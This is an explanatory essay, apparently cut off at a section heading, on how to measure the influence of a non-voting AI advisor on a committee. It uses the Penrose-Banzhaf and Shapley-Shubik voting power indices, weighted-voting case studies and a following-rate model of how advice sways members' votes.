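# How to measure the power of an AI advisor that has no vote in a committee

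## What has to be measured: votes, influence and success in a committee

Voting power is a committee member's ability to affect what the committee decides. Mathematicians, lawyers and political scientists have studied it since the 1940s, for bodies such as the Council of the European Union, the US Electoral College and the UN Security Council, and have devised indices that compute it from the voting rule. The two best known are the Penrose-Banzhaf measure and the Shapley-Shubik index. Both measure only the power that comes from having a vote, so a participant who argues, recommends or drafts the resolution but has no vote has zero power on either index, even if the members take the advice every time.

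AI systems now hold non-voting advisory positions on company boards and in at least one national cabinet. Voting power indices are still useful for measuring their power but are not enough, since an advisor without a vote can affect a decision only through the people who have one.

### AI advisors on boards and in government

An early case of a non-voting AI advisor comes from International Holding Company (IHC) of Abu Dhabi, the largest listed firm in the United Arab Emirates. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the company was adding an AI-powered observer, Aiden Insight, to its board. The company's own announcement (IHC, 2024) said the system would attend board meetings as a "non-voting observer", with duties ranging from risk assessment to compliance monitoring. Aiden Insight attended its first meeting on 6 May 2024. In a statement the next day, IHC (2024) credited it with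 recommendations for raising revenue and a plan for cutting costs, and claimed that its analysis had helped the board to decide well. The statement is good evidence that the seat exists, but it is poor evidence of influence because it names no decision that went differently because of the system. The company introduced a second version in May 2025, according to Aletihad's *International Holding Company unveils next-gen AI observer* (2025).

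Newer AI systems advise cabinets and company boards. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the Emirati cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* page now describes it as an advisory member on all federal, ministerial and government company boards. On 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved another system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, which according to the website tbreak uses 32 specialised AI advisors to analyse policies and legislation and recommend next steps. Birchall's *Bots in the boardroom* (2026) recounts that Lloyds Banking Group in Britain acknowledged in April 2026 that it uses an AI agent to support its board, reportedly for agenda planning and for analysis before high-level meetings.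 AI systems with a vote remain rare. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented a digital director with a vote, called SKAI, in *First in the Region* (2025). Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator holds that the appointment breaches national law, and that SKAI stays on the board as a pilot.

In the extreme form of influence without a vote, a board is accustomed to acting on an advisor's instructions. *No vote, but still responsible?* (Edgar, 2026), written for New Zealand's Institute of Directors, explains that the law may then treat the advisor as a shadow director, with a director's accountability. The label hardly fits a machine, because a machine cannot bear personal responsibility in law. But the underlying test, whether the board still exercises its own judgement, also applies to an AI advisor, and the remaining task is to quantify it.

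### The committee as a voting game

The formal theory starts from what one can define exactly. A simple voting game, as Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, sets it out, consists of a finite set N of members and a function v that sorts every subset S of them, called a coalition, into one of two classes. If the members of S can pass a proposal by voting yes together, v(S) = 1 and S is a winning coalition. If they cannot, v(S) = 0 and S is losing. The word coalition is a little misleading, because its members need not have agreed on anything; they just happen to vote the same way. Three conditions keep out perverse rules:

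- if nobody votes yes, the proposal fails: v(∅) = 0;
- if everybody votes yes, it passes: v(N) = 1;
- extra yes votes never turn a winning coalition into a losing one.

Every member votes yes or no, and there are no abstentions.

Many such games can be described more briefly by a quota and a weight for each member, written [q; w₁, …, wₙ]. A coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least q. Napel's opening example is a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and decide by simple majority. The largest member has more than three times the votes of the smallest, but any two members can pass a proposal and none can do so alone. All three are therefore in the same position, and the game is equivalent to [2; 1, 1, 1].

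That game is the example from here on. Three members, A, B and C, have one vote each, and a proposal passes with at least two yes votes. The winning coalitions are AB, AC, BC and ABC. Before each vote, an AI advisor recommends yes or no, and all three members hear the recommendation.

A member is pivotal when, given how the others vote, the member's own vote settles the result. (Other writers use "decisive" or "critical" for the same thing.) With three members there are eight ways the votes can fall:

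| A | B | C | Result | Pivotal members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | passes | none |
| yes | yes | no | passes | A, B |
| yes | no | yes | passes | A, C |
| no | yes | yes | passes | B, C |
| yes | no | no | fails | B, C |
| no | yes | no | fails | A, C |
| no | no | yes | fails | A, B |
| no | no | no | fails | none |

Each member is pivotal in four of the eight divisions. When the committee is unanimous, nobody is pivotal, because no single member could have changed the result by switching.

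The opposite case is a dummy, a player whose vote, or lack of one, never changes the result. Dummies can be hard to spot. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) gives the example of Luxembourg in the European Economic Community of 1958. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, with a quota of twelve. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so their yes votes always added up to an even number. Luxembourg's vote could have changed the result only if they added up to exactly eleven, so it had no voting power from 1958 to 1972.

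The AI advisor can be written into the game as a fourth player with weight zero, [2; 1, 1, 1, 0]. Adding it to any coalition leaves the total weight unchanged, so it is a dummy, and Napel notes that most power indices satisfy the requirement of assigning zero to every dummy. The zero is correct because the voting rule gives the advisor no power, but it leaves out whatever happened before the vote.

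### Power, success and luck

An agent is successful when the result is the one it wanted, whatever caused that result. For an AI system, the recommendation can stand in for what it wanted, so success can be measured by counting how often the committee decides as the advisor recommended. This count is easy to make from the minutes, but it is a bad measure of power because it doesn't show whether the advisor influenced the decisions.

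Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, mention a disenfranchised citizen whose preferences happen to match those of the voting majority. She gets what she wants at every election but has no power. They make this precise using an agent's menu, the set of results the agent could bring about by changing its own input while everyone else's stays fixed. A pivotal voter's menu contains both yes and no, while the citizen's contains a single result, which is always the one she likes.

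Suppose an AI advisor to the committee of three puts each recommendation in a sealed envelope that nobody opens until after the vote, and every recommendation turns out to match the result. The advisor's success rate is 100 per cent. If each member votes by an independent toss of a fair coin, each is on the winning side in six of the eight possible divisions, a success rate of 75 per cent. Measured by success, the advisor is therefore more powerful than a voting member, even though its recommendations could not have influenced the vote.

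Success is a misleading measure of influence because, as Felsenthal and Machover put it, it "runs together luck and genuine influence", a formulation they credit to the political theorist Brian Barry. Luck is the part of an agent's success that it would have had without any influence. All of the envelope's success is luck, and so is part of A's. If A's vote counted for nothing, the result would still agree with A's coin half the time, so only the remaining 25 percentage points come from having a vote. Luxembourg had no influence in the 1958 Council but was successful in 32 of the 64 possible divisions. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure starts from the rate of success and removes this luck.

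If the members instead open the envelopes before the vote and follow the recommendations, the advisor's success rate is still 100 per cent. Nobody could tell the two committees apart from the minutes alone, although the advisor has no influence in the first and decides every result in the second. The success rate can also understate an advisor's influence. Birchall describes a company where a director asks the AI to argue against every deal. If the board likes buying companies, that advisor will often be on the losing side, but it may still have stopped a few purchases. And if A, B and C distrusted their advisor so much that they always voted against its recommendation, it would never succeed, even though its recommendation determined every result.

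### Influence over the result, or a share of the prize

In the literature, "power" in a committee has had two meanings, which Felsenthal and Machover call I-power and P-power. Writers mixed them up for decades.

I-power is influence over whether the proposal passes. Members vote on the merits as they see them, the result affects everybody however they voted, and a secret ballot would make no difference. P-power is a member's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning side divides among its members. In this case, members vote to be on the winning side, and they bargain and make binding agreements beforehand. A secret ballot would not work, because nobody could check who had kept the agreements.

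The two meanings give different numbers even for three members. Suppose the committee switches from majority rule to unanimity. A, B and C are still interchangeable, so each still expects a third of the prize. But each member's influence, on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, falls from 1/2 to 1/4, because a member is now pivotal only if both of the others vote yes, which happens one time in four if they vote by coin toss.

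The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that prize-sharing describes an unusual kind of committee. Most committees decide whether to take some action, and nobody can divide the consequences among those who voted for it. The objection is even stronger for an advisor without a vote, which can't belong to a winning coalition and so can never receive a share of the prize. Power as influence over the result can still apply to such an advisor, because members vote on the merits as they see them and advice can change their view.

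This does not yet rule out the Shapley-Shubik index. Felsenthal and Machover tie that index to the prize, and *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) rejects as spurious the usual justification for it, in which voters join a coalition in random order. Napel, by contrast, treats both indices as weighted averages of the difference a member makes to the various coalitions, and compares choosing an index to choosing among maps of the same ground. Basteck and Lojkine likewise note that either index can be obtained as a probability of being decisive. If they are right, and the mathematics supports them, one can use the Shapley-Shubik index to measure influence without assuming a prize, as long as one accepts its assumption about how likely the different divisions are.

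### A priori, a posteriori and actual power

A priori power is the power a member has from the decision rule alone. The calculation ignores who the members are, what they want and what is on the agenda. It treats every possible division of yes and no votes as equally likely, as if each member voted by tossing a fair coin. Political scientists have objected that no real committee behaves like this. Felsenthal and Machover agree, but reply that the purpose is to judge the rule. They compare equal a priori power to equality before the law, which is formal and does not guarantee equal attainment.

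A posteriori power is calculated from the observed or estimated pattern of votes instead of coin tosses. If A and B have voted alike on every proposal in the minutes, C has never been pivotal. On this evidence, C's a posteriori power is zero, while its a priori power is 1/2.

Actual power is the influence that someone really has over these decisions, with these colleagues. It depends on how persuasive they are, what the others want and how strongly they want it. Felsenthal and Machover use "actual" and "a posteriori" interchangeably, which does little harm when people exert influence through their own votes, but the difference is large for advice. Suppose A and B always vote alike because C phones them both the evening before and persuades them. Every vote is then three to nil and C is never pivotal, even though C controls the outcome. If C lost the vote but kept making the calls, C would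 be in the position of an advisor.

Felsenthal and Machover conceded in 2003 that nobody had a satisfactory practical way of measuring actual power. But they required any theory of it to produce the a priori values when there is no information about preferences and interactions. Any model of advice can be checked against this condition. If the advisor's influence is set to zero and the members vote by tossing coins, each of the three should return to exactly 1/2.

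Basteck and Lojkine think the division between a priori and actual power can be avoided. In their framework, an agent's menu is the set of outcomes it can bring about given the other agents' preferences, whether those preferences are imaginary or real. The idea extends to an advisor if we count the members' readiness to follow it as part of the decision procedure. The advisor's menu then contains both outcomes exactly when the opposite recommendation would have produced the opposite decision. Only empirical evidence can show when this is the case.

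### The order of the work

Measuring the advisor's power starts with the members' own power, because advice affects the outcome only through their votes. Persuading C, for example, changes nothing when A and B already agree. The next step is to model how advice affects votes. The main quantity in this model is the following rate, f, the probability that a member votes as the advisor recommends instead of by his or her own opinion.

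Once a channel is in place, the measure has to be based on the committee's results, because the advisor has no vote that could be pivotal. The measure must compare the results with the advisor to the results either without it (the removal effect) or with the opposite recommendation (the reversal effect). The two comparisons can give different numbers.

The next step is to separate influence from agreement that would have occurred anyway. An advisor and three members who read the same papers will often agree even if the advice stays in a sealed envelope, and the calculation has to remove that agreement. Data collection comes last, because only then is it clear which facts about a real committee are needed. The most important is what the members thought before they heard the advice, which ordinary minutes usually leave out because they record only the votes.

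## Computing the power of the members who vote

Both standard indices measure a member's power by going through the ways the others might vote and counting how often the member is pivotal. They differ only in how much weight they give each of those ways.

The committee of three is too symmetrical to show the difference well, since A, B and C always have equal power. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful first example. Its three members, X, Y and Z, have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and a proposal passes if the yes votes weigh more than 0.6. X and Y together reach only 0.5, as does Z alone, so the winning coalitions are XZ, YZ and XYZ. Z can block any proposal but needs X or Y to pass one.

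### The Penrose-Banzhaf measure

For a member i of a committee with n members, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure is

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The bracket equals 1 if S loses on its own but wins once i joins, and 0 otherwise. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such coalitions, so βᵢ is the share of them in which i is pivotal. It is also the probability that i is pivotal when every other member tosses a fair coin.

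With three members there are four coalitions to check for each. For X they are:

| Others voting yes | Weight without X | Weight with X | Is X pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0.25 | no, fails either way |
| Y | 0.25 | 0.5 | no, fails either way |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.75 | yes |
| Y and Z | 0.75 | 1 | no, passes either way |

X and Y are each pivotal in one case out of four, so each has a measure of 1/4. Z cannot pass anything alone, but adding it to X, Y or XY turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so its measure is 3/4. Z therefore has three times the power of X, although it has only twice the weight.

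The three values add up to 5/4. They need not add up to 1, because two members can be pivotal in the same division and in some divisions nobody is. Many writers divide each value by the total, which here gives 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. Napel advises care with this normalised version because it is no longer a probability. In the committee of three, A's measure of 1/2 becomes 1/3 when normalised. Under unanimity the measure drops to 1/4, but the normalised value is still 1/3. The original figure shows how often a vote changes the result, which is what matters to an advisor trying to win that vote.

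The measure also determines a member's probability of success if all divisions are equally likely. The probability of being on the winning side is then 1/2 + βᵢ/2. This is 3/4 for A, matching the 75 per cent found from the eight divisions, 5/8 for X and 7/8 for Z. The formula no longer holds when some divisions are more likely than others.

Larger committees need a computer but not a clever one. For a board of 21 there are about a million coalitions to check for each member. Where many members have similar weights, Napel describes a shortcut with polynomials. Multiply the weights of the example by four, so that they become 1, 1 and 2 and a proposal needs 3. For Z, multiply out one factor for each of the other members:

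(1 + x)(1 + x) = 1 + 2x + x².

The coefficient of each power of x is the number of coalitions with that weight. Here one coalition has weight 0, two have weight 1, and one has weight 2. Z is pivotal when the others' combined weight is 1 or 2, which is true of three of the four coalitions, as before. For very large bodies, one can estimate a member's power by drawing random coalitions and counting how often that member is pivotal.

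### The Shapley-Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published their index in 1954. Suppose the members join the yes side one after another. At some point the coalition goes from losing to winning, and the member who joins at that point is pivotal for that ordering. A member's index is the share of all n! orderings in which he or she is the pivotal one. X, Y and Z can line up in six ways:

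| Ordering | Weight after each step | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | Z |
| X, Z, Y | 0.25, 0.75, 1 | Z |
| Y, X, Z | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | Z |
| Y, Z, X | 0.25, 0.75, 1 | Z |
| Z, X, Y | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | X |
| Z, Y, X | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | Y |

The values are 1/6 for X, 1/6 for Y and 2/3 for Z. A committee's values always add up to 1, because every ordering has exactly one pivotal member. In the committee of A, B and C, whoever comes second is pivotal. Each member comes second in two of the six orderings, so each has a value of 1/3.

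The same numbers come out of a formula that looks much like the Penrose-Banzhaf one:

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where s is the number of members in S. The factor in front counts the orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, as a share of all orderings. For n = 3 it equals 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when S has two. Z is pivotal for X, for Y and for XY, which makes 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. In the Penrose-Banzhaf measure each of the four coalitions would count for 1/4. The whole disagreement between the indices lies in these factors: Shapley and Shubik's formula puts more weight on very small and very large coalitions and less on those in between.

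### Fair coins or a shared inclination

The factorials make it hard to judge whether such a weighting is reasonable. Philip Straffin found a more intuitive interpretation, which Napel summarises. Straffin assumes that each member has a propensity p, the probability of voting yes on the next proposal, and that nothing is known about p, so any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Under Straffin's independence assumption, each member's probability of voting yes is unrelated to anyone else's. Each member votes yes half the time on average, so the votes behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. This leads to the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. Under his homogeneity assumption, all members vote yes with the same probability p, which might be 0.9 for a popular proposal and 0.2 for an unpopular one. This leads to the Shapley-Shubik index.

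One can check this for A, who is pivotal when B and C disagree. If each member votes yes with the same probability p, B and C disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The average over all values of p between 0 and 1 is 2 · (1/2 − 1/3) = 1/3, the Shapley-Shubik value. With fair coins, p is 1/2 and the probability is also 1/2. Z is pivotal unless X and Y both vote no, so Z is pivotal with probability 1 − (1 − p)². This averages to 2/3 over all p and equals 3/4 at p = 1/2.

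With a shared propensity, B and C vote alike two times out of three instead of one time out of two, and A has no influence when they do. This is still a mild and particular form of agreement, and neither index can represent the correlations found in real committees.

### Which index suits which committee

Felsenthal and Machover reserve the Shapley-Shubik index for the division of a prize. They argue that this index can be justified only by the general axioms for dividing the gains of cooperation, since Shapley and Shubik themselves called the orderings of voters "just a convenient conceptual device". They also point out that Penrose had his measure in 1946, eight years before Shapley and Shubik, and justified it by probability alone, without bargaining or game theory.

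That seems too strict, because Napel gives two settings in which the orderings have a meaning. In one, supporters join a proposal in order of enthusiasm. The pivotal member is then the least enthusiastic of those whose votes are needed, and can ask for concessions on the details. In the other, the committee chooses a point on a scale, such as the size of a budget. Each member has a preferred amount, and under majority rule the median amount beats every other. If the preferred amounts are independent draws from the same distribution, all orderings along the scale are equally likely, and a member's Shapley-Shubik index is the probability that the committee chooses that member's preferred amount. When A, B and C set a budget this way, each has a one-third chance of getting exactly the amount they prefer.

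The Penrose-Banzhaf measure therefore suits a committee that votes yes or no on finished proposals, with each member judging separately. The Shapley-Shubik index suits a committee that negotiates the content of a proposal along a scale, or whose members judge proposals by a common standard. It is also the traditional choice for a committee that divides a fixed sum, although Napel thinks the nucleolus, another solution from game theory, has better foundations in bargaining theory. The committee of three votes on finished proposals, so we use the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, which gives each member a power of 1/2.

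Evidence from actual votes doesn't settle which index is better. de Raaij and colleagues describe a study of US presidential elections by Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, which found that close results were more common than lopsided ones, contrary to the Shapley-Shubik assumption. But the winner's share of the vote did not move closer to one half as the number of voters grew, the way it would if voters tossed coins. Dennis Leech, who studied shareholders of British companies, found that the Penrose-Banzhaf index matched the literature on who controls a company much better than the Shapley-Shubik index did.

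The choice between the Shapley-Shubik and Penrose-Banzhaf indices matters less for how members rank than for how much power each is assigned. Napel notes that the two indices never rank two members in opposite orders in a game with weights and a quota. In his example [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the largest member has 45 per cent of the total on the Shapley-Shubik index and 44 per cent on the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index.

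### How power shrinks as a committee grows

For a committee of n members with one vote each and simple majority, there is a handy approximation. Let n be odd, n = 2k + 1. A member is pivotal when the other 2k split evenly, and with fair coins the probability of that is

β = (2k)!/(k! · k!) · 1/2²ᵏ.

Stirling's formula approximates a factorial by m! ≈ √(2πm) · (m/e)ᵐ. Put into the fraction, it gives

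(2k)!/(k! · k!) ≈ √(4πk) · (2k/e)²ᵏ / [2πk · (k/e)²ᵏ] = 2²ᵏ/√(πk).

The powers of two cancel, which leaves β ≈ 1/√(πk). Since k is roughly n/2, the result is

β ≈ √(2/(πn)).

| Members | Exact measure | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.461 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.357 |
| 9 | 0.273 | 0.266 |
| 15 | 0.209 | 0.206 |
| 101 | 0.080 | 0.079 |

For a committee of three, the approximation is about 8 per cent too low, and one may as well count the combinations of votes directly. From about nine members, it is accurate enough for most purposes.

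Each member's power falls with the square root of the committee's size, so a committee with four times as many members leaves each of them with half the power. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, which gives each of n equal members a power of 1/n, each would have a quarter. Penrose applied the square-root result to councils whose members represent countries or regions of different sizes. He concluded that each delegate's power should be proportional to the square root of the population represented if citizens everywhere are to have the same indirect influence.

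### High quotas and the town of Victor

The coin-toss model suits simple majority best, because the yes votes cluster around one half, which is also the quota. When a proposal needs three quarters, the power calculation depends entirely on events that hardly ever happen in the model. On a board of 21 equal members tossing coins, only 1.3 per cent of proposals would reach that threshold, and a member would be pivotal 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 17.6 per cent under simple majority.

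The Board of Supervisors of Ontario County, New York, has 21 members, who represent towns and city wards of very different sizes and cast weighted votes. Since a 1967 judgment, New York law has required such boards to match each representative's voting power, not just their weight, to their share of the population, and to prove it with a computer analysis. The county commissioned one of the researchers behind *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* to work out the weights for several quotas. For its voting power to match its 14.1 per cent of the population, Victor, the largest town, needed 13.2 per cent of the weight under a simple majority, 14.9 per cent under a two-thirds quota and 26.5 per cent under a three-quarters quota.

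Victor has more than 25 per cent of the weight, so it can block any proposal that needs three quarters. The next largest town, Farmington, has 12.6 per cent of the population but gets less than half of Victor's weight. Yet these weights are acceptable by the Penrose-Banzhaf index, because Victor has almost exactly 14.1 per cent of the power.

A high quota reduces differences in power. Under unanimity, every member can block a proposal, so all have the same power, however unequal their weights. A quota of three quarters has part of this effect, so a large town in a county needs a disproportionate weight to stay more powerful than the small ones. The same effect occurs at the International Monetary Fund, where some decisions require 85 per cent of the votes. Leech calculated that the United States had 17.5 per cent of the votes but 6.5 per cent of the power, and that it would need 67.5 per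 cent of the votes to have 17.5 per cent of the power.

De Raaij and colleagues propose to keep the independent votes and change the coin. Each member votes yes with a probability equal to the quota, so that the yes votes cluster around the threshold and close results become common. A coalition S of the other members then counts with the factor pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹, where s is again its size and p is the quota. On the board of 21 equal members, the probability of being pivotal under a three-quarters rule rises from 1.5 to 20 per cent. For X, Y and Z, with p = 0.6, the calculation runs:

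- X is pivotal when Z votes yes and Y votes no: 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24, and the same holds for Y with X and Y exchanged;
- Z is pivotal when X or Y or both vote yes: 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.84.

Divided by their sum, these values become 2/11, 2/11 and 7/11.

The main argument for the new index is a theorem about large committees. As members keep joining, the ratio of two members' powers should ideally approach the ratio of their weights, provided no weight exceeds a fixed limit. Among indices that treat members alike and let them vote independently, only the one with p equal to the quota has this property at every quota, apart from some irregular sequences of weights. The new index also did well in a practical test on the 16 New York counties with weighted voting, for which the researchers computed weights at a three-quarters quota. In seven of them, the ordinary index gave the largest town a veto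 that its population did not justify. With the new index, the largest town's weight was always slightly below its population share, so a town in Hamilton County with just over a quarter of the population lost its veto.

There are two reservations about the new index. The researchers prove that for every quota above one half and every yes-probability, one can construct a case in which a tiny member ends up with a veto, though they expect such cases to be rare when the probability is close to the quota. The more serious reservation for small committees is that the index depends on how the quota is written, even when this doesn't affect who wins. If X, Y and Z need more than 0.7 instead of more than 0.6, the winning coalitions are the same, but Z's value rises from 0.84 to 0.91. The researchers reply that the quota is fixed in their application and that the ambiguity disappears in large bodies.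 It remains in a committee of three, where "two votes out of three" can mean more than one half, which gives A the familiar 1/2, or at least two thirds, which gives 4/9. For simple majority, the fair coin needs no correction and is the better choice.

### More than two options, and AI models that vote

Committees also choose among several candidates or plans. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) extends the Penrose-Banzhaf measure to such choices. Every member ranks the options, and all combinations of rankings are equally likely. A member's index is the probability that the winner changes when that member's ranking is replaced with a different one chosen at random, scaled so that a dictator gets 1 and a member who never affects the outcome gets 0. With two options, the index is identical to the Penrose-Banzhaf measure.

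Their example is a hiring committee of three groups with 6, 5 and 3 votes. With two candidates, any two groups decide, and each group has a power of 1/2. With three candidates, power depends on the method of counting:

| Method | Group with 6 | Group with 5 | Group with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places wins) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Borda (2 points for first place, 1 for second) | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
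| Copeland (most victories in pairwise votes wins) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Suppose the largest group ranks the candidates b, c, a, the middle group ranks them a, b, c, and the smallest group ranks them c, b, a. Under Borda's method, b wins with 20 points, c gets 12 and a gets 10. The largest group could change the winner with four of its five other possible rankings, the middle group with three, and the smallest group with none. Computing the index requires repeating this count for all 216 combinations of rankings.

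Kurz and colleagues leave open why a ranking changes, but mention lobbying from outside as one possible cause. In that case, a member's index can also measure how much an outsider would gain by changing that member's mind. An advisor is such an outsider, and it has more to gain from persuading the group with 5 votes than the group with 3 under Borda's method, but not under plurality.

Computer scientists use the same indices for AI models that do vote. In an ensemble, each model votes on the label for, say, an image. The label with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, set the value of a group of models at 1 if its vote gives the correct label, 1/2 if the correct label ties with one other, and 0 if it loses. A model's Banzhaf value is the average change in this number when the model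 joins a group. If three models choose between two labels and two of the models are right, each correct model has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. The wrong one has −1/4, because it creates a tie whenever it joins one correct model alone.

No voter in an ordinary committee can have negative power, since an extra yes vote never defeats a proposal. The values for ensembles can be negative because they measure a contribution to correct answers, not control over the result. They are useful for choosing models. In a test with CLIP, an AI model that matches images to descriptions, Sarpe and colleagues treated 22 wordings of the description as voters. Keeping only the wordings with the highest values generally gave better results than keeping all of them. The values would be a poor guide to power, because a model that swings the vote towards wrong answers has influence but gets a low value.

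### Why an agent without a vote gets zero

The AI advisor, here a, enters the committee of three as a dummy with weight zero, and the proof that both indices give it no power takes one line:

v(S ∪ {a}) = v(S) for every coalition S, so every bracket in either formula is 0, and so is the sum.

The extra player's power is zero whether the brackets are weighted using fair coins, a shared propensity or a yes-probability equal to the quota, and no data about how the members vote could change that. Adding this player also leaves the other players' power unchanged. A is now pivotal for four of the eight coalitions without A, so the proportion is still 1/2, and A's Shapley-Shubik index is still 1/3.

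The bracket compares S with S ∪ {a} while holding S fixed, so the zero means only that adding the advisor changes nothing once the votes are set. The members may have voted differently without the advice, which works by changing who is in S. Suppose A is for a proposal, C is against it, and the advisor persuades B to switch from no to yes. The yes side grows from A to AB and the proposal passes, but both indices attribute the change entirely to B.

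## Modelling how an advisor without a vote can decide the result

Measuring an advisor's influence requires a model of what each member thinks before hearing the advice and how the advice changes their vote. Even a very simple model lets us compare the advisor's influence with a member's power.

### The following rate

Suppose the advisor recommends yes or no, and A, B and C each decide separately whether to follow the recommendation. Each member follows it with probability f, called the following rate. Otherwise the member votes by their own opinion, which is again the toss of a fair coin.

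After a yes recommendation, a member votes yes either by following it or because the coin happens to come up yes. The probability of a yes vote is

q = f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2.

The proposal passes if two or three members vote yes, which has the probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 1/2 + (3f − f³)/4.

After a no recommendation, yes and no swap roles, and the probability of passing is 1/2 − (3f − f³)/4. The reversal effect is the difference between these two probabilities:

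R = (3f − f³)/2.

At f = 0.5, the proposal passes 84 per cent of the time after a yes recommendation and 16 per cent after a no, so R is 0.69. Counting followers leads to the same figure:

| Members who follow | Probability at f = 0.5 | Advisor's effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/8 | 0 |
| one | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| two | 3/8 | 1 |
| three | 1/8 | 1 |

With one follower, the advisor in effect has that member's vote, which is pivotal half the time. With two, it has a majority, so the remaining member can't change the result. Weighting each effect by its probability gives 11/16, or about 0.69.

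A's own opinion changes the result only if A votes by it, which has probability 1 − f, and B and C vote differently, which has probability 2q(1 − q) = (1 − f²)/2. The power of A's own opinion is the product of these probabilities, (1 − f)(1 − f²)/2, which is 0.19 at f = 0.5. A's vote is pivotal more often, because it can also be pivotal when A follows the advisor.

| Following rate | Advisor's reversal effect | Power of A's own opinion | Probability that A's vote is pivotal |
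|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When each member follows the advisor about one time in four (f ≈ 0.24), the advisor has as much influence on the result as any one member's own opinion, 0.36 in both cases. At f = 0, each member's influence returns to 1/2, which meets the condition that Felsenthal and Machover set for any theory of actual power.

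The rate at which members follow the advisor, f, is lower than the rate at which they agree with it. At f = 0.5, a member follows the advisor half the time and otherwise flips a coin. The coin flip matches the recommendation half the time, so the member votes as the advisor recommends three times out of four. Real members may agree with the advisor even more often without following it, because they share its opinions.

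### Why small following rates matter in large committees

The advisor's influence grows with the size of the committee, while each member's shrinks. At a following rate of 0.2 the figures are:

| Members | Advisor's reversal effect | Power of one member's own opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 101 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

In the committee of 101, about 20 members follow the advisor on an average proposal and 81 toss coins. The coin-tossers mostly cancel each other out. Their typical lead for one side is about √81, or 9 votes, so 20 votes that all go the same way nearly always settle the matter. The number of followers grows in proportion to the committee, but the typical lead among the others grows only with its square root. For large committees a good approximation is

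R ≈ 2Φ(f√n/√(1 − f²)) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With 101 members, a following rate of only 0.07 is enough for a reversal effect of one half.

This result depends on the members deciding separately whether to follow the advice. Suppose the chair announces before each vote whether the advice is credible, and every member accepts the chair's judgement. Then all members follow the advice with probability f and otherwise none do, so the reversal effect is f in a committee of any size. For the committee of 101, the effect is 0.2 instead of 0.96. For the committee of three at f = 0.5, it is 0.5 instead of 0.69.

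It also depends on the coins being fair, and work on Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much. The theorem concerns questions with a correct answer. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. To study voters who are not independent, mathematicians introduced an opinion leader who does not vote but whom each voter follows with a fixed probability, which is the same as the following-rate model. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) traces this model to Boland, Proschan and Tong, who assumed that the leader was exactly as competent as the voters. Goodin and Spiekermann later dropped that assumption and found that the theorem no longer holds once the leader's influence passes a threshold.

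The version of the threshold that Karge uses has a simple explanation. Let Δ be the margin by which members, judging alone, are more likely to choose the correct option than any other. If the leader backs a wrong option, followers add f to its share of the votes, while everyone else gives the correct option a lead of (1 − f)Δ. In a large group the correct option still wins as long as (1 − f)Δ is greater than f, that is, if

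f < Δ/(1 + Δ).

With two options and members who are right 65 per cent of the time, Δ is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.23.

The same inequality applies to power if "correct" is taken to mean "what the members are inclined to choose anyway". Members modelled as fair coins have no margin, so the threshold is zero, and in a large enough committee the advisor decides the result at any following rate above zero. The fair coin is therefore the most favourable assumption for the advisor. If each of the 101 members instead has a 65 per cent chance of favouring a proposal, it passes almost certainly after a yes recommendation and about two times out of three after a no. The reversal effect drops from 0.96 to about 0.34, and it would approach zero in still larger committees. The figure of 0.96 measures the advisor's influence on questions that divide the members evenly.

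Karge's own contribution is to translate the following rate, f, into a correlation. If the leader and the members are equally competent, the correlation between any two members' votes is f², so members who follow half the time have a correlation of 0.25. The formula assumes that members have independent opinions until they hear the leader. This is rarely true of people who sit on the same committee, so the square root of the correlation between votes in the minutes is not a reliable estimate of the following rate.

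### From inclinations to votes

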